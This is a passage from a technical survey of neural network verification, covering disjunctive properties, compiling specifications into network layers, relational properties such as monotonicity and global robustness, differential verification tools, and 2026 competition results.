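On these networks, splitting alone did better than joint weights alone. Combining them always did best, but the gain over α,β-CROWN ranged from 0.6 to 12.2 percentage points. Joint reasoning probably explains only part of the largest gain. Suresh and colleagues also tested GCP-CROWN on that network, and it reached 60.2% by tightening its relaxation with additional inequalities while still treating the images separately.

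### Formulas that mix "and" and "or"

α,β-CROWN rewrites a mixed property in conjunctive normal form. Each clause is then an "or" that the tool checks entry by entry, and the clauses go on the stack separately. Suppose the property requires both A and B, or else C, where A itself is "D or E". The rewritten property is

> (D or E or C) and (B or C)

C now appears in both clauses, and this copying can make the number of clauses grow exponentially. If a property has n alternatives that each require two conditions, the rewritten property has 2ⁿ clauses, because each clause takes one condition from each alternative. With 20 alternatives, that is more than a million clauses. The expanded counterexample query has the same number of conjunctions.

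The rewritten property still contains only 2n different expressions, and a tool can bound all of them in one backward pass. If the tool relies on separate bounds, expanding the formula doesn't help it prove the property on a given box, because every clause contains a proven condition exactly when some alternative has both of its conditions proven. The tool could therefore check the original formula directly. Separate clauses do let the tool cut the box differently for each one, but this can put up to 2ⁿ entries on the stack. Joint weights make the expansion harder to avoid, because each clause may need its own weights.

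Banerjee and Singh run into this growth. For a ten-class network, "the first image is classified correctly" is a conjunction of nine comparisons. Joining two such conditions with "or" produces 81 clauses, and joining five produces 59,049. Their tool jointly refines only a limited number of these clauses, so it may miss a proof, but the bounds it computes remain valid.

An SMT solver searches the original clauses without writing out the full list of cases. Suppose a query has 20 clauses of two alternatives each, and the first alternatives of two clauses contradict each other. The solver records that they cannot occur together, which eliminates a quarter of the roughly one million cases in one step. The solver still has to go through exponentially many cases in the worst case, but it can avoid this when a few conflicts are enough to settle the query.

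Verifiers that run the alternatives as separate queries usually lose information between runs, such as which combinations of node states are impossible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extended Marabou to save these combinations and pass them to a SAT solver in later queries. This made three kinds of repeated analysis, including verification with input splitting, up to 1.9 times faster.

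Elsaleh and colleagues' method learns conflicts, which are combinations of node states that are impossible under a given query. A conflict is guaranteed to hold for a later query only if that query's input and output sets lie inside those of the earlier one. Shrinking the input box meets this condition, but switching to a different alternative of the same "or" generally does not. For example, a combination that is impossible when weak left beats strong right may be possible when weak right beats strong right. A conflict learned from the whole "or" remains valid for every alternative, because each alternative lies inside it.

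## Compiling a specification into network layers

Planet's users could check a formula containing "or" by giving the network an extra output whose sign shows whether the formula holds. The same technique works with bound propagation, so a tool that can bound one output can check any Boolean combination of linear inequalities. Layers added in front of the network can encode the precondition in a similar way.

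### One output for a whole formula

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, used such an output so that they could compare different verifiers within one framework. They treat a property as a Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs. An inequality c·y > b becomes the expression F = c·y − b, which is positive exactly when the inequality holds. The connectives then become arithmetic:

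> "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0" becomes max(F₁, F₂) > 0
>
> "F₁ > 0 and F₂ > 0" becomes min(F₁, F₂) > 0

These can be nested, so "(A and B) or C" becomes max(min(A, B), C). As in VNN-LIB 2.0, "not" is unnecessary. Bunel and colleagues use max-pooling units for the max, and get the min by changing signs before and after. ReLU nodes also work:

> max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The compiled network grows only in proportion to the formula. The earlier property, with 20 alternatives of two conditions each, expands to more than a million clauses, but compiling it takes 20 mins and 19 maxes, or 39 extra ReLU nodes. The problem is no easier, as Bunel and colleagues point out in their 2020 version, because the search may still have to go through the cases, which are now inside the network.

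### The slope of the added node

The property "x ≥ −0.1 or x ≤ 0.1", with x between −1 and 1, was the smallest example in which separate bounds fail. Its two expressions are x + 0.1 and 0.1 − x, so the compiled output is

> y = x + 0.1 + ReLU(−2x)

The ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the node is unstable and the tool bounds it from below with a line of slope α. This gives y ≥ (1 − 2α)x + 0.1, whose minimum over the box is 0.1 − |1 − 2α|.

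| Slope α | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 |
| ½ | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.9 |

Using slope 0 or 1 amounts to checking only one part of the "or". Slope ½ proves the property, as does any slope between 0.45 and 0.55. Gradient ascent from 0 or 1 moves the slope towards ½, so a tool that optimises its slopes will find the proof, while one that always picks 0 or 1 has to split the box.

This works because a + α(b − a) equals (1 − α)a + αb, so the slope is the weight in the weighted-combination rule for "or". With more alternatives, the slopes of the added nodes multiply together and can produce any set of weights. Backward substitution also starts from the output, so it combines the alternatives before it relaxes the network's own ReLUs, which gives a tighter bound than the reverse order. A user can therefore check the alternatives of an "or" jointly with a tool written to check one output at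 a time.

"And" behaves differently. Suppose a network returns its two inputs unchanged, each between −1 and 1, and the property is "x₁ ≥ −1.1 and x₂ ≥ −1.1". Separate bounds prove both parts at once, each with a margin of 0.1. The compiled output is

> y = x₁ + 1.1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU now has a minus sign, so a lower bound on y uses the ReLU's upper line, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This gives y ≥ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.1, whose minimum is −0.9. The tool cannot tighten this bound by adjusting the upper line, because its slope is fixed. Splitting once on the new node fixes the bound but only recreates the two separate proofs. A compiler for a bound propagation tool should therefore leave the parts of an outermost "and", such as the list of rivals in a robustness property, as separate outputs.

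Long formulas contain many such nodes. *RampoNN* (2025) deals with signal temporal logic, a language for requirements over time, in which "always" is a min over time steps and "eventually" is a max. The paper describes the ReLU encoding as exact but its bounds as excessively loose, so it uses smooth polynomials instead. As a result, its compiled network only approximates the formula.

### Layers in front of the network

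The extra first layer that turns a box into a zonotope is the simplest case of a more general method. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) calls for two networks built by hand rather than trained, one that generates the permitted inputs from a box and one that tests the outputs. Both represent their sets exactly. For example, to generate two numbers in increasing order, the first network takes two unrestricted numbers and sorts them.

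Sorting is just what the precondition x₁ ≤ x₂ requires in the earlier example with two scores, s₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and s₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the property is s₁ ≥ s₂. Let a and b range freely between −1 and 1, and set

> x₁ = min(a, b) and x₂ = max(a, b)

Every generated pair satisfies the precondition, and every permitted pair can be generated by setting a = x₁ and b = x₂. With the ReLU formulas above, x₁ − x₂ equals −ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a). If both ReLU nodes get the same lower slope, a and b cancel and the upper bound on x₁ − x₂ is 0. This means s₂ is always zero, so the tool proves the property without a split.

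A slightly different encoding makes the proof harder. A compiler could use one fewer node by writing the max as b + ReLU(a − b), which reuses the node from the min. The function is the same, but x₁ − x₂ is now a − b − 2ReLU(a − b), whose upper bound is 0 only with slope ½. With slope 0 or 1 the bound is 2, the same as without the precondition. The tool must then optimise the slopes for the hidden nodes as well as for the output. α,β-CROWN does this, according to its developers' description in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

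The alternative is to keep the square as the input set and compile the implication "x₁ > x₂ or s₁ ≥ s₂" at the output end. The best bound without a split is then −⅔, because the hidden nodes' ranges are still computed over the whole square.

Some input sets have no generator. ReLU layers compute a continuous function, so they map a box to a set that is closed, bounded and connected. The sixth ACAS Xu property covers an intruder to the left or to the right, so its input set consists of two separate boxes, which ReLU layers cannot produce from a single box. They also cannot generate the set for a strict precondition such as x₁ < x₂, because a generated set always includes its boundary.

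A bounded polytope always has a generator. If x₂ must lie between two limits that depend on x₁, the layers can compute min(max(x₂, lower limit), upper limit), which leaves permitted values unchanged and moves the others to the nearest limit. Boetius and Leue use the same operation, with fixed limits, to keep a perturbed input inside the network's valid range. With many variables, the compiler must compute the limits on each variable from the variables before it, and the number of inequalities can grow very quickly.

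Boetius and Leue prove that the composed network satisfies its simple property exactly when the original network satisfies the original property. They leave experiments to future work and name α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts general computation graphs.

### From one property to several robustness problems

Compilation can also turn a general property into the one kind of property that a tool already supports. Adversarial attacks are fast search methods that look for an input change that makes a classifier switch classes, so they can find violations of robustness properties only. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, present a tool called DNNF that rewrites other properties in this form:

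1. DNNF negates the property and expands it into an "or" of "and"s. Each alternative becomes a separate problem.
2. A layer in front of the network stretches a cube with sides from 0 to 1 into the smallest box that contains the alternative's inputs.
3. An extra connection carries the inputs past the network, so that an inequality can mention both inputs and outputs.
4. For each inequality, a new ReLU node outputs zero if the inequality holds and a positive number if it fails. The sum of these nodes is the score of class 0, and class 1 always scores zero.

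The robustness property is that class 0 always scores higher. It fails exactly when the sum is zero, meaning that all the inequalities of the negated property hold at once.

DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a 200 by 200 pixel image and predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision. One property requires the angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead if the probability is at most 0.1. The angle can exceed that limit to either side, so DNNF creates two problems. In the problem for angles above 5 degrees, an image with probability 0.3 and angle 4 gets a score of about 1.2, because its probability is 0.2 too high and its angle about 1 degree too small to violate the property. An attack then searches for a change to the image that lowers the score to zero.

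A sum of ReLUs also gives a useful bound. For "x ≥ −0.1 or x ≤ 0.1", the class 0 score is ReLU(x + 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − x). Setting both lower slopes to 1 cancels x and gives a lower bound of 0.2. This encoding adds two nodes instead of the one needed for the max, but slopes at the end of their range are now sufficient.

Shriver and colleagues compared six falsifiers (five attacks and a random tester) with four verifiers, allowing one hour per problem:

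| Networks | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two car-steering networks | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Two digit classifiers | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The verifiers could not load DroNet because it contains connections that skip layers. They did well on the small ACAS Xu networks, where the falsifiers found only three additional violations. These results concern the search for violations. DNNF never proves a property, according to its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

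DNNV, a front end by the same researchers, applies the reduction to verifiers, which can prove the resulting properties. DNNV's *Property Reduction* describes a version for tools that check output values instead of classes, in which the sum has to stay above zero. DNNV increased the number of benchmarks that verifiers support, partly by simplifying networks, but the gain varied by tool. Shriver and colleagues report that Planet went from supporting 5 of 19 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13.

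Both tools remain in use. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network to imitate a physical system. It then uses DNNF to look for behaviour that breaks a requirement, and DNNV to call verifiers.

### Agate and the single merged model

DNNF expands a property into alternatives, which can produce exponentially many problems, each with its own copy of the network. Agate, which David Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, puts all these problems into one model. One way to do this is to take the minimum of their scores, because the property holds only if no score reaches zero.

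Agate runs an attack and a proof search on this model in parallel. The proof search splits the input box and uses plain interval bounds, which have no slopes to adjust, so it depends heavily on the encoding. For "x ≥ −0.1 or x ≤ 0.1", the sum of ReLUs needs only two pieces, split at zero, because the first ReLU is at least 0.1 on the right half and the second is at least 0.1 on the left. The max version, x + 0.1 + ReLU(−2x), needs six pieces if Agate keeps halving the box, because x appears in both terms.

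Agate came last of the thirteen tools. Besides the parser's lack of strict inequalities, Shriver's description in the competition report notes that the tool could not run networks in which the shape of an array depends on the input. A late bug in the code that converts counterexamples also produced invalid ones. Shriver says the bug contributed to the poor result and has since fixed it. Agate entered 17 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks, so it could not score on the other seven. Its placing is therefore weak evidence against merged models. Its reliance on interval bounds would probably have been enough to keep it well behind the leaders, most of which use tighter bounds.

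### Operators, ties and rounding

A compiled model is useful only if the verifier supports its operations. For Reluplex, Bunel and colleagues had to write the max with ReLUs. The formula a + ReLU(b − a) was not enough because it needs a connection that carries a past the ReLU, and a plain layered network has none. They used a lower limit l on b instead:

> max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l

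The second node is always active, so it adds no case to the search, but the compiler has to compute l first.

Planet has a built-in max and can split on which input is the largest. Before a split, it requires the max to be at least as large as every input, which is enough for its linear program to find the joint bound for an "or". Its upper limit is looser and, for two values between 0 and 1, allows the max to be as large as their sum.

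Some recent tools also have gaps in the operations they support. The operations that LeCates and Wu list for Luna include ReLU, addition and subtraction, but not max or concatenation, the usual way to place a network's inputs beside its outputs. A compiler can avoid concatenation by multiplying the inputs and outputs by their weights separately and adding the results. Merging several networks caused more trouble in the DNNF study, where none of the general verifiers could run the combined model for 291 properties that compare two image classifiers.

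Strict inequalities complicate the encoding because a ReLU is zero at the boundary as well as beyond it. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues wrote properties with ≥ but searched for counterexamples with an output of at most zero, so an output of exactly zero would satisfy the property and still count as a violation. The 2020 version uses > in the property, which removes the conflict.

DNNF replaces "less than b" with "at most the largest number below b that the computer can represent". In 32-bit floating point, the largest number below 5 is about 4.9999995. No 32-bit number lies between them, but many verifiers reason about real numbers, and for those verifiers the rewritten query leaves out possible violations between the two values.

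In DNNF's encoding, every violation produces a tie, with both classes at zero. Many programs resolve a tie in favour of the first class, which here means "no violation". Shriver and colleagues avoided this misreading in their random tester by counting a tie as a violation, and any tool given such a problem has to do the same.

Rounding can change the sign of a compiled formula. Let a be −100,000,000 and b be −0.1, so both parts of an "or" fail. The difference b − a is 99,999,999.9, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 100,000,000. Adding a gives 0, although the true maximum is −0.1. A built-in max would return −0.1 because it only selects one of its inputs. Few networks have outputs this large, but smaller errors of the same kind matter for properties that hold by a narrow margin.

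### The compiled file and the deployed network

A proof about a compiled model establishes the original property only if the compiler translated that property correctly. Shriver and colleagues and Boetius and Leue each prove that their constructions preserve the answer, but these proofs cover the mathematics, not the code that implements it. A compiler that gets one sign wrong can produce a model that is easy to verify but does not represent the intended property.

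An invalid counterexample is easier to catch than a wrong proof, which leaves no input to test. Anyone can run a reported counterexample through the original network and check the original formula. DNNV automatically runs it through the original network before testing the property. This kind of check detects errors like Agate's invalid counterexamples.

An engineer who has to certify a network also wants the proof to refer to the deployed file, but the compiled file has extra layers at one or both ends. If the compiler copies the weights unchanged, a reviewer can remove the added layers and compare the rest with the deployed file. This comparison fails if the compiler also simplifies the network. DNNV, for example, merges batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the layer before it. The function stays the same in exact arithmetic, but the weights and the rounding change.

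It is safer for the verifier to compile the specification internally, as Agate does. The user submits the deployed network and a separate VNN-LIB query, so the proof record refers to the deployed network's file. The user still has to trust the compiler, but does not have to keep a second model file in sync with the first.

The deployed network file can leave out part of the system. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) notes that software often rescales inputs before they reach the network, and that neither the network file nor VNN-LIB records this step. In DNNV's example for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the program subtracts 0.286 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.353. A user who wants to allow pixel changes of up to 0.1 but forgets to divide that bound by 0.353 will verify changes of only up to 0.035.

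Compiling the rescaling into the first layer removes this source of error, because the user can then state the property in ordinary pixel values. CAISAR, the verification platform that Alberti and colleagues describe, automates this kind of graph editing. It turns parts of a specification into network operations and passes the result to nine existing, unmodified verifiers. If a system rescales its inputs, the edited model can be closer than the original network file to what actually runs.

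## Properties that compare several runs or several networks

Most of the properties so far concern a single run of one network. A property is relational if it compares several runs of one network, or runs of different networks. For example, a bank may want its scoring network never to lower an applicant's credit score because of a higher income. A counterexample requires two applicants who differ only in income, where the one who earns more gets the lower score.

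### Four properties over two runs

In the table, f is a network, g is a second network, and x and x′ are two inputs from the same box.

| Property | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and all other inputs are equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Global robustness | Each input differs by at most ε | f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ |
| Dependency fairness | All inputs are equal except a sensitive attribute, such as gender | f gives x and x′ the same class |
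| Equivalence | x = x′ | f(x) and g(x′) differ by at most δ |

In the last row, g may be a retrained, pruned or quantised version of f. For classifiers, an engineer may only need f and g to choose the same class.

Local robustness also involves two inputs, but one is a fixed data point whose class is already known, so a counterexample needs only one new run. A competition benchmark on aircraft maintenance treats monotonicity similarly. Ladner and colleagues describe its properties as shifts of 5% to 20% from a given data point.

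A classifier that uses at least two classes cannot satisfy global robustness if the property requires every pair of nearby inputs to get the same class, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the requirement only where the network's confidence is high. A softmax function turns the class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. If the confidence at x is above a threshold, every input within ε of x must get the same class as x.

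*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker version of the 2024 property that applies only if the confidence is above the threshold at both inputs. Suppose the threshold is 80% and changing a few pixels turns "dog" with 95% confidence into "cat" with 60%. This violates the 2024 property but not the 2026 one. The 2026 property suits a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person.

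### A second copy in an SMT solver

To encode a second run in SMT, the user copies the network's variables and constraints, then adds linear inequalities that relate the two inputs. For equivalence, the copy uses the weights of the second network, g. Linear arithmetic with ReLU can express every part of these properties exactly except softmax.

Such a query is much harder to solve because the two copies have separate ReLU nodes. With n undecided nodes in each copy, the worst-case number of cases grows from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check two copies over a wide region only for networks with a few dozen nodes.

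In 2024, Athavale and colleagues duplicated the network in Marabou and replaced softmax with a linear approximation. They repeated the query with different thresholds to find the lowest confidence at which the network is globally robust or fair. They tested the method on networks with at most 15 ReLU nodes. The approximation becomes less accurate as the number of classes grows. According to the 2026 paper, its error can reach 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 with five classes, which leads to false counterexamples.

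As with single-run properties, the early tools did not accept every query that the logic could express. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method for comparing two networks but did not compare it with Reluplex, because Reluplex did not support the purely linear hidden layers in the combined network.

### Two runs in one network file

In a format that allows only one network, comparing two runs requires a merged model, or product network, which takes x and x′ as one long input and runs a copy of the network on each. A final layer can then subtract one output from the other. The merged file does not indicate that the copies could share bounds, which is one reason Roy and colleagues let users declare the copies separately in VNN-LIB 2.0. A verifier may still merge them internally.

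Product networks made some relational properties usable before version 2.0. The nn4sys benchmark, which also comes in version 1.0, includes monotonicity properties for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 nn4sys instances. The benchmark also contains ordinary limits on prediction error, and Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the 194 instances concern monotonicity.

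Merging puts the query in a form the tool can read, but two difficulties remain for bound propagation, one at the inputs and one at the hidden nodes.

### Pairs of inputs that do not form a box

A box limits each of the product network's inputs separately, so it can't express the relations between them. This is easy to fix for equivalence, because both networks can take the same input variables. Fairness is almost as easy, because the two copies share every input except the sensitive attribute, and the user writes one query for each pair of values the attribute can take.

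An obvious encoding of global robustness, x′ = x + d with d between −ε and ε, is not exact, as Athavale and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper. If x lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, then x′ can be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report a counterexample outside the network's input range. Restricting x to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps x′ in range but excludes some permitted pairs of inputs, so the verifier could miss a real violation.

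They use three independent numbers instead of two. With p, q and q′ each between −1 and 1, they set

> x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q′

The shared number p moves both inputs together, while q and q′ move them apart by at most 0.1. Both inputs stay between 0 and 1, and every permitted pair comes from at least one choice of p, q and q′. Athavale and colleagues checked the proof of this in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

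Their tool uses zonotopes, but the formula is also a linear map from a box, so a verifier that accepts only boxes could use it as an extra first layer. Boetius and Leue solve the same problem by clipping x + d to the input range. This is also exact and needs only two numbers for each original input, but the clipping adds nonlinear nodes.

Monotonicity needs nonlinear nodes in any case. For a single input between 0 and 1, the pairs with x ≤ x′ form a triangle. A linear map from a box only produces shapes that are symmetric about their centre, so it can produce the hexagon of permitted pairs for global robustness but not this triangle. Boetius and Leue generate the triangle with the sorting layers described earlier.

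However, their published formula for monotonicity orders the two values of input i but mistakenly lets the other inputs differ between the runs. If the two values of input i are equal, either run can count as the first, so the property forces both outputs to be equal even when the other inputs differ. Only a network whose output depends only on input i could satisfy it. Sharing the other inputs between the runs fixes this and reduces the number of free variables from 2n to n + 1.

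Branch and bound can also fail here by skipping pairs of inputs. If a tool splits the range from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and puts both runs in the same half, it never checks the pair 0.48 and 0.52. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by splitting p, q or q′ instead of the inputs. Splitting p at zero gives one piece in which the inputs range from 0 to 0.55 and another in which they range from 0.45 to 1. The overlap ensures that every close pair lies inside at least one piece.

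### Errors that no longer cancel

The second difficulty arises even when both runs have the same input. Take a network with one ReLU node and an input x between −1 and 1, and compare two copies of it. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero. To find an upper limit for it, bound propagation uses the upper line for the first copy and a lower line for the second:

> ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = ½ + (½ − α)x

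The best slope is α = ½, which cancels x and leaves an upper bound of ½. The tool keeps the connection between the two inputs but treats the errors of the two relaxations as independent. If the network adds up the outputs of a layer of 50 such nodes, these errors can sum to 25, although the true difference is still zero.

Small differences between the runs hardly change the result:

| Comparison, with inputs between −1 and 1 | Separate upper bound | True maximum |
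|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′), inputs at most 0.1 apart | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(1.01x) − ReLU(x), slightly changed weight | 0.505 | 0.01 |

The last row is the kind of comparison that matters after quantisation. Its bound is about 50 times too large, so an engineer cannot use it to check whether the two networks agree within 0.05.

A linear program with Planet's triangle constraints has the same weakness. At x = 0, the triangle allows one copy to output ½ and the other to output 0. An SMT-based verifier can therefore avoid the error only by splitting into cases. Splitting on node states also works for bound propagation. For identical inputs, one split at x = 0 is enough. But a product of two aircraft networks has 600 ReLU nodes, and a bound propagation tool may have to split many of them before the errors are small enough.

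Athavale and colleagues show the same effect for zonotopes. They compare two identical copies of a network with two hidden nodes, one of which is unstable. A zonotope adds a new variable for the approximation error at every unstable node, so the two copies have separate error variables. Subtracting the two outputs gives a range from −1 to 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0. Part of this gap comes from the example's loose enclosure of the unstable node. The tightest standard zonotope would give a range from −½ to ½, the same error as above.

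### Methods that reuse ordinary verifiers

Boetius and Leue's hand-built layers before and after the network also work with two copies of the network. For global robustness, the last layers subtract the largest difference between the two copies' outputs from δ, and the result is negative exactly when the property fails.

Boetius and Leue also express a version for classifiers with an additional class that means "not robust here". The property holds for a pair of runs if either run outputs this class or both output the same ordinary class, so a network can satisfy it by outputting the additional class near its decision boundaries.

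The added layers solve the input problem but do not connect the hidden nodes of the two copies, so the relaxation errors remain independent. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that specialised techniques are still necessary and mention the Interleaving Twin Encoding, a method for verifying global robustness. They see their framework as a way to compare general verifiers with specialised ones, and to check global properties for which no specialised verifier exists.

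CertiFair, Khedr and colleagues' method for verifying fairness, makes the problem easier by restricting which inputs it compares. It assumes that some inputs are categorical, meaning that they take one of a few separate values, and divides the input space by these values. According to the 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues, it compares only pairs of inputs within the same part and counts a difference in class as a violation. A network that passes such a check cannot change its decision when only continuous inputs change.

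This restriction is serious for a bank, because a network that approves loans above a certain income would fail even if it treated men and women identically. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the approach suits fairness but not robustness. The approach is an alternative to their own definition, but their objection follows directly from how the method divides the inputs.

### Bounding the difference directly

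Differential verification calculates bounds on the difference between two runs at every layer, alongside the bounds for each run. The calculation for a layer's weights is exact. If one network has weights W₁ and the other W₂, then

> W₁x − W₂x′ = W₁(x − x′) + (W₁ − W₂)x′

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the second adds the effect of changed weights. For two runs of one network, the second term is zero. For equivalence, the difference starts at zero, and only the second term can introduce one.

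At a ReLU node, the method uses the fact that the output never changes by more than the input, and never in the opposite direction. If the two inputs to a node differ by d, the outputs differ by something between 0 and d. Where d ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, two lines enclose the output difference e:

> l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ e ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

The size of the error now depends on how far apart the runs are instead of on the node's whole range. For the three comparisons above, the upper bounds are 0, 0.1 and 0.01, all exact. When x′ is at least as large as x, the method also gives a lower bound of 0 on the output difference, which proves that a single ReLU is monotone. Separate linear bounds only show that ReLU(x′) − ReLU(x) is at least −½.

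*ReluDiff* introduced the idea in 2020 for pairs of networks, and researchers have since applied it to a growing range of properties. VeryDiff, a later tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes to compare pairs of networks. RaVeN, the method presented in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, tracks the difference between two runs of one network. It covers monotonicity, among other properties, and handles sigmoid and tanh activations.

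*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to pairs of networks with different activation functions. Networks that work on encrypted data often use polynomials in place of functions such as ReLU, and an engineer needs to know how far the polynomial network can deviate from the original. At each node, the method jointly bounds the difference caused by differing inputs and the difference caused by approximating the original function with a polynomial.

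Differential verification works well only if corresponding nodes in the two networks behave alike. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* describes the advantage as applying to networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Rounding or pruning the weights usually satisfies this condition. Retraining from scratch usually does not, because the new network's hidden nodes may behave completely differently even if its outputs are almost the same. Subtracting the networks node by node then produces large differences that cancel only at the end. Athavale and colleagues add that the benefit depends on the property, especially for classifiers.

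### Splitting on differences

Bounds on the difference can still be too loose, so some tools combine them with branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which splits on the sign of the difference between two runs at a chosen node, so each case fixes which run has the larger value there. RABBit, the tool described earlier for comparing several perturbed images, instead splits on whether a single node is active.

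Splitting on the sign of d makes the enclosure above as tight as possible. If d is positive, the output difference lies between 0 and d, and two straight lines describe this region exactly. But the output difference's exact value still depends on which nodes are active, so SABRE can split on every difference and still fail to prove a true property. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that SABRE remains incomplete for this reason.

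SABRE chooses the next split by estimating how much each node's difference contributes to the looseness of the final bound. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 global robustness problems involving aircraft advisories, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. SABRE was faster and solved more problems than methods that split on individual nodes. It also outperformed a version that chose its splits at random.

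### Larger networks with confidence thresholds

In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues combine differential zonotopes with the three-number encoding of input pairs in a tool called TwoSafe. They also replace the 2024 treatment of softmax with a simpler rule. If the confidence is above τ, the highest score must exceed every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9, this margin is about 2.2.

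The rule is exact for two classes. With five, a score that exceeds each of the other four by 2.2 has a confidence of only about 0.69, so the rule includes some outputs that the property does not cover. This is safe because it only makes TwoSafe check more pairs than necessary. The condition is now linear, so the tool can use a linear program for each combination of different classes that the two runs might produce. Five aircraft advisories give 20 such combinations.

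The table compares TwoSafe with the 2024 method based on Marabou. Both tools had two hours for each query, ε was 0.001, and the confidence threshold applied to only one of the two inputs.

| Network | ReLU nodes | Inputs | Threshold | 2024 method | TwoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Particle classification | 80 | 16 | 0.99 | Timeout | 2.4 s |
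| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 5 | 0.7 | Timeout | 6,742 s |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 5 | 0.99 | Timeout | 182 s |
| Human activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.6 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify, so the number of nodes is a poor measure of difficulty. Its training included a penalty on large weights, which probably helped. The aircraft network has six hidden layers, so errors can build up more. The aircraft result is less global than the property's name suggests, because the test lets both angles vary freely but restricts the distance and the two speeds to narrow ranges. For activity recognition, the proof covers the whole input range.

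The guarantees apply to very small changes. When ε was ten times larger, TwoSafe proved the property for activity recognition only at a threshold of 0.99. At 0.8 and 0.9 it timed out, and at lower thresholds it ran out of memory. The version that requires high confidence at both inputs was easier to prove, taking 11 seconds at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to that version.

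### The relational benchmarks in the 2026 competition

The two relational benchmarks written only in VNN-LIB 2.0 are monotonic_acasxu_2026 and isomorphic_acasxu_2026. Both use the aircraft advisory system, and each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks when they wrote their report, so it does not give the exact properties. The names suggest that the first checks whether an output moves in one direction as an input increases, and that the second compares networks with the same structure. The second includes 50 networks, five more than the original aircraft system, so some must be new or modified.

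| Tool | Monotonic: counterexamples | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Isomorphic: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| CORA | 47 | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| NNV | 50 | – | – | – |

Every instance in the monotonic benchmark had a counterexample, so no tool proved anything on it. This is unsurprising if the networks were never trained to be monotone. The results show that five tools can read a relational query and search for violations, but not how well they handle independent relaxation errors. Two other entrants, n2v and SuperSimple, signed up for every benchmark but do not appear in the results for either of these benchmarks.

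The isomorphic benchmark is a better test, since 46 of its properties hold. PyRAT proved 40 of them, the second-highest number, but found none of the four counterexamples. CEA, a French research organisation, has developed PyRAT since 2019, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024). In the competition report, PyRAT's developers say that "relational zonotopic domains" let it handle the new relations between inputs and networks.

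They do not explain these domains further. In general, zonotopes suit the task because two runs can share variables, as with p in the earlier formula, and the shared part cancels when the tool subtracts one run from the other. CORA also uses zonotopes but proved only 28 of the properties, so zonotopes alone do not explain PyRAT's result.

α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances. Its description in the competition report does not mention a differential method, so ordinary linear bounds with branch and bound may have been enough for networks with five inputs. Splitting the inputs makes most ReLU nodes stable in small boxes, and stable nodes add no relaxation error. This would not work for networks that read images, and neither benchmark contains one.

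## Nonlinear properties and input sets

Reluplex never accepted nonlinear properties, so they were not lost in the move from Reluplex to linear bound propagation. Its logic was linear arithmetic plus ReLU, which meant a user could not limit the product of two outputs or restrict the inputs to a disc. Marabou later added products and some smooth functions. The SMT solvers that accept nonlinear properties are mainly Z3 and dReal, which are general-purpose solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic, so they are the fair comparison for bound propagation.

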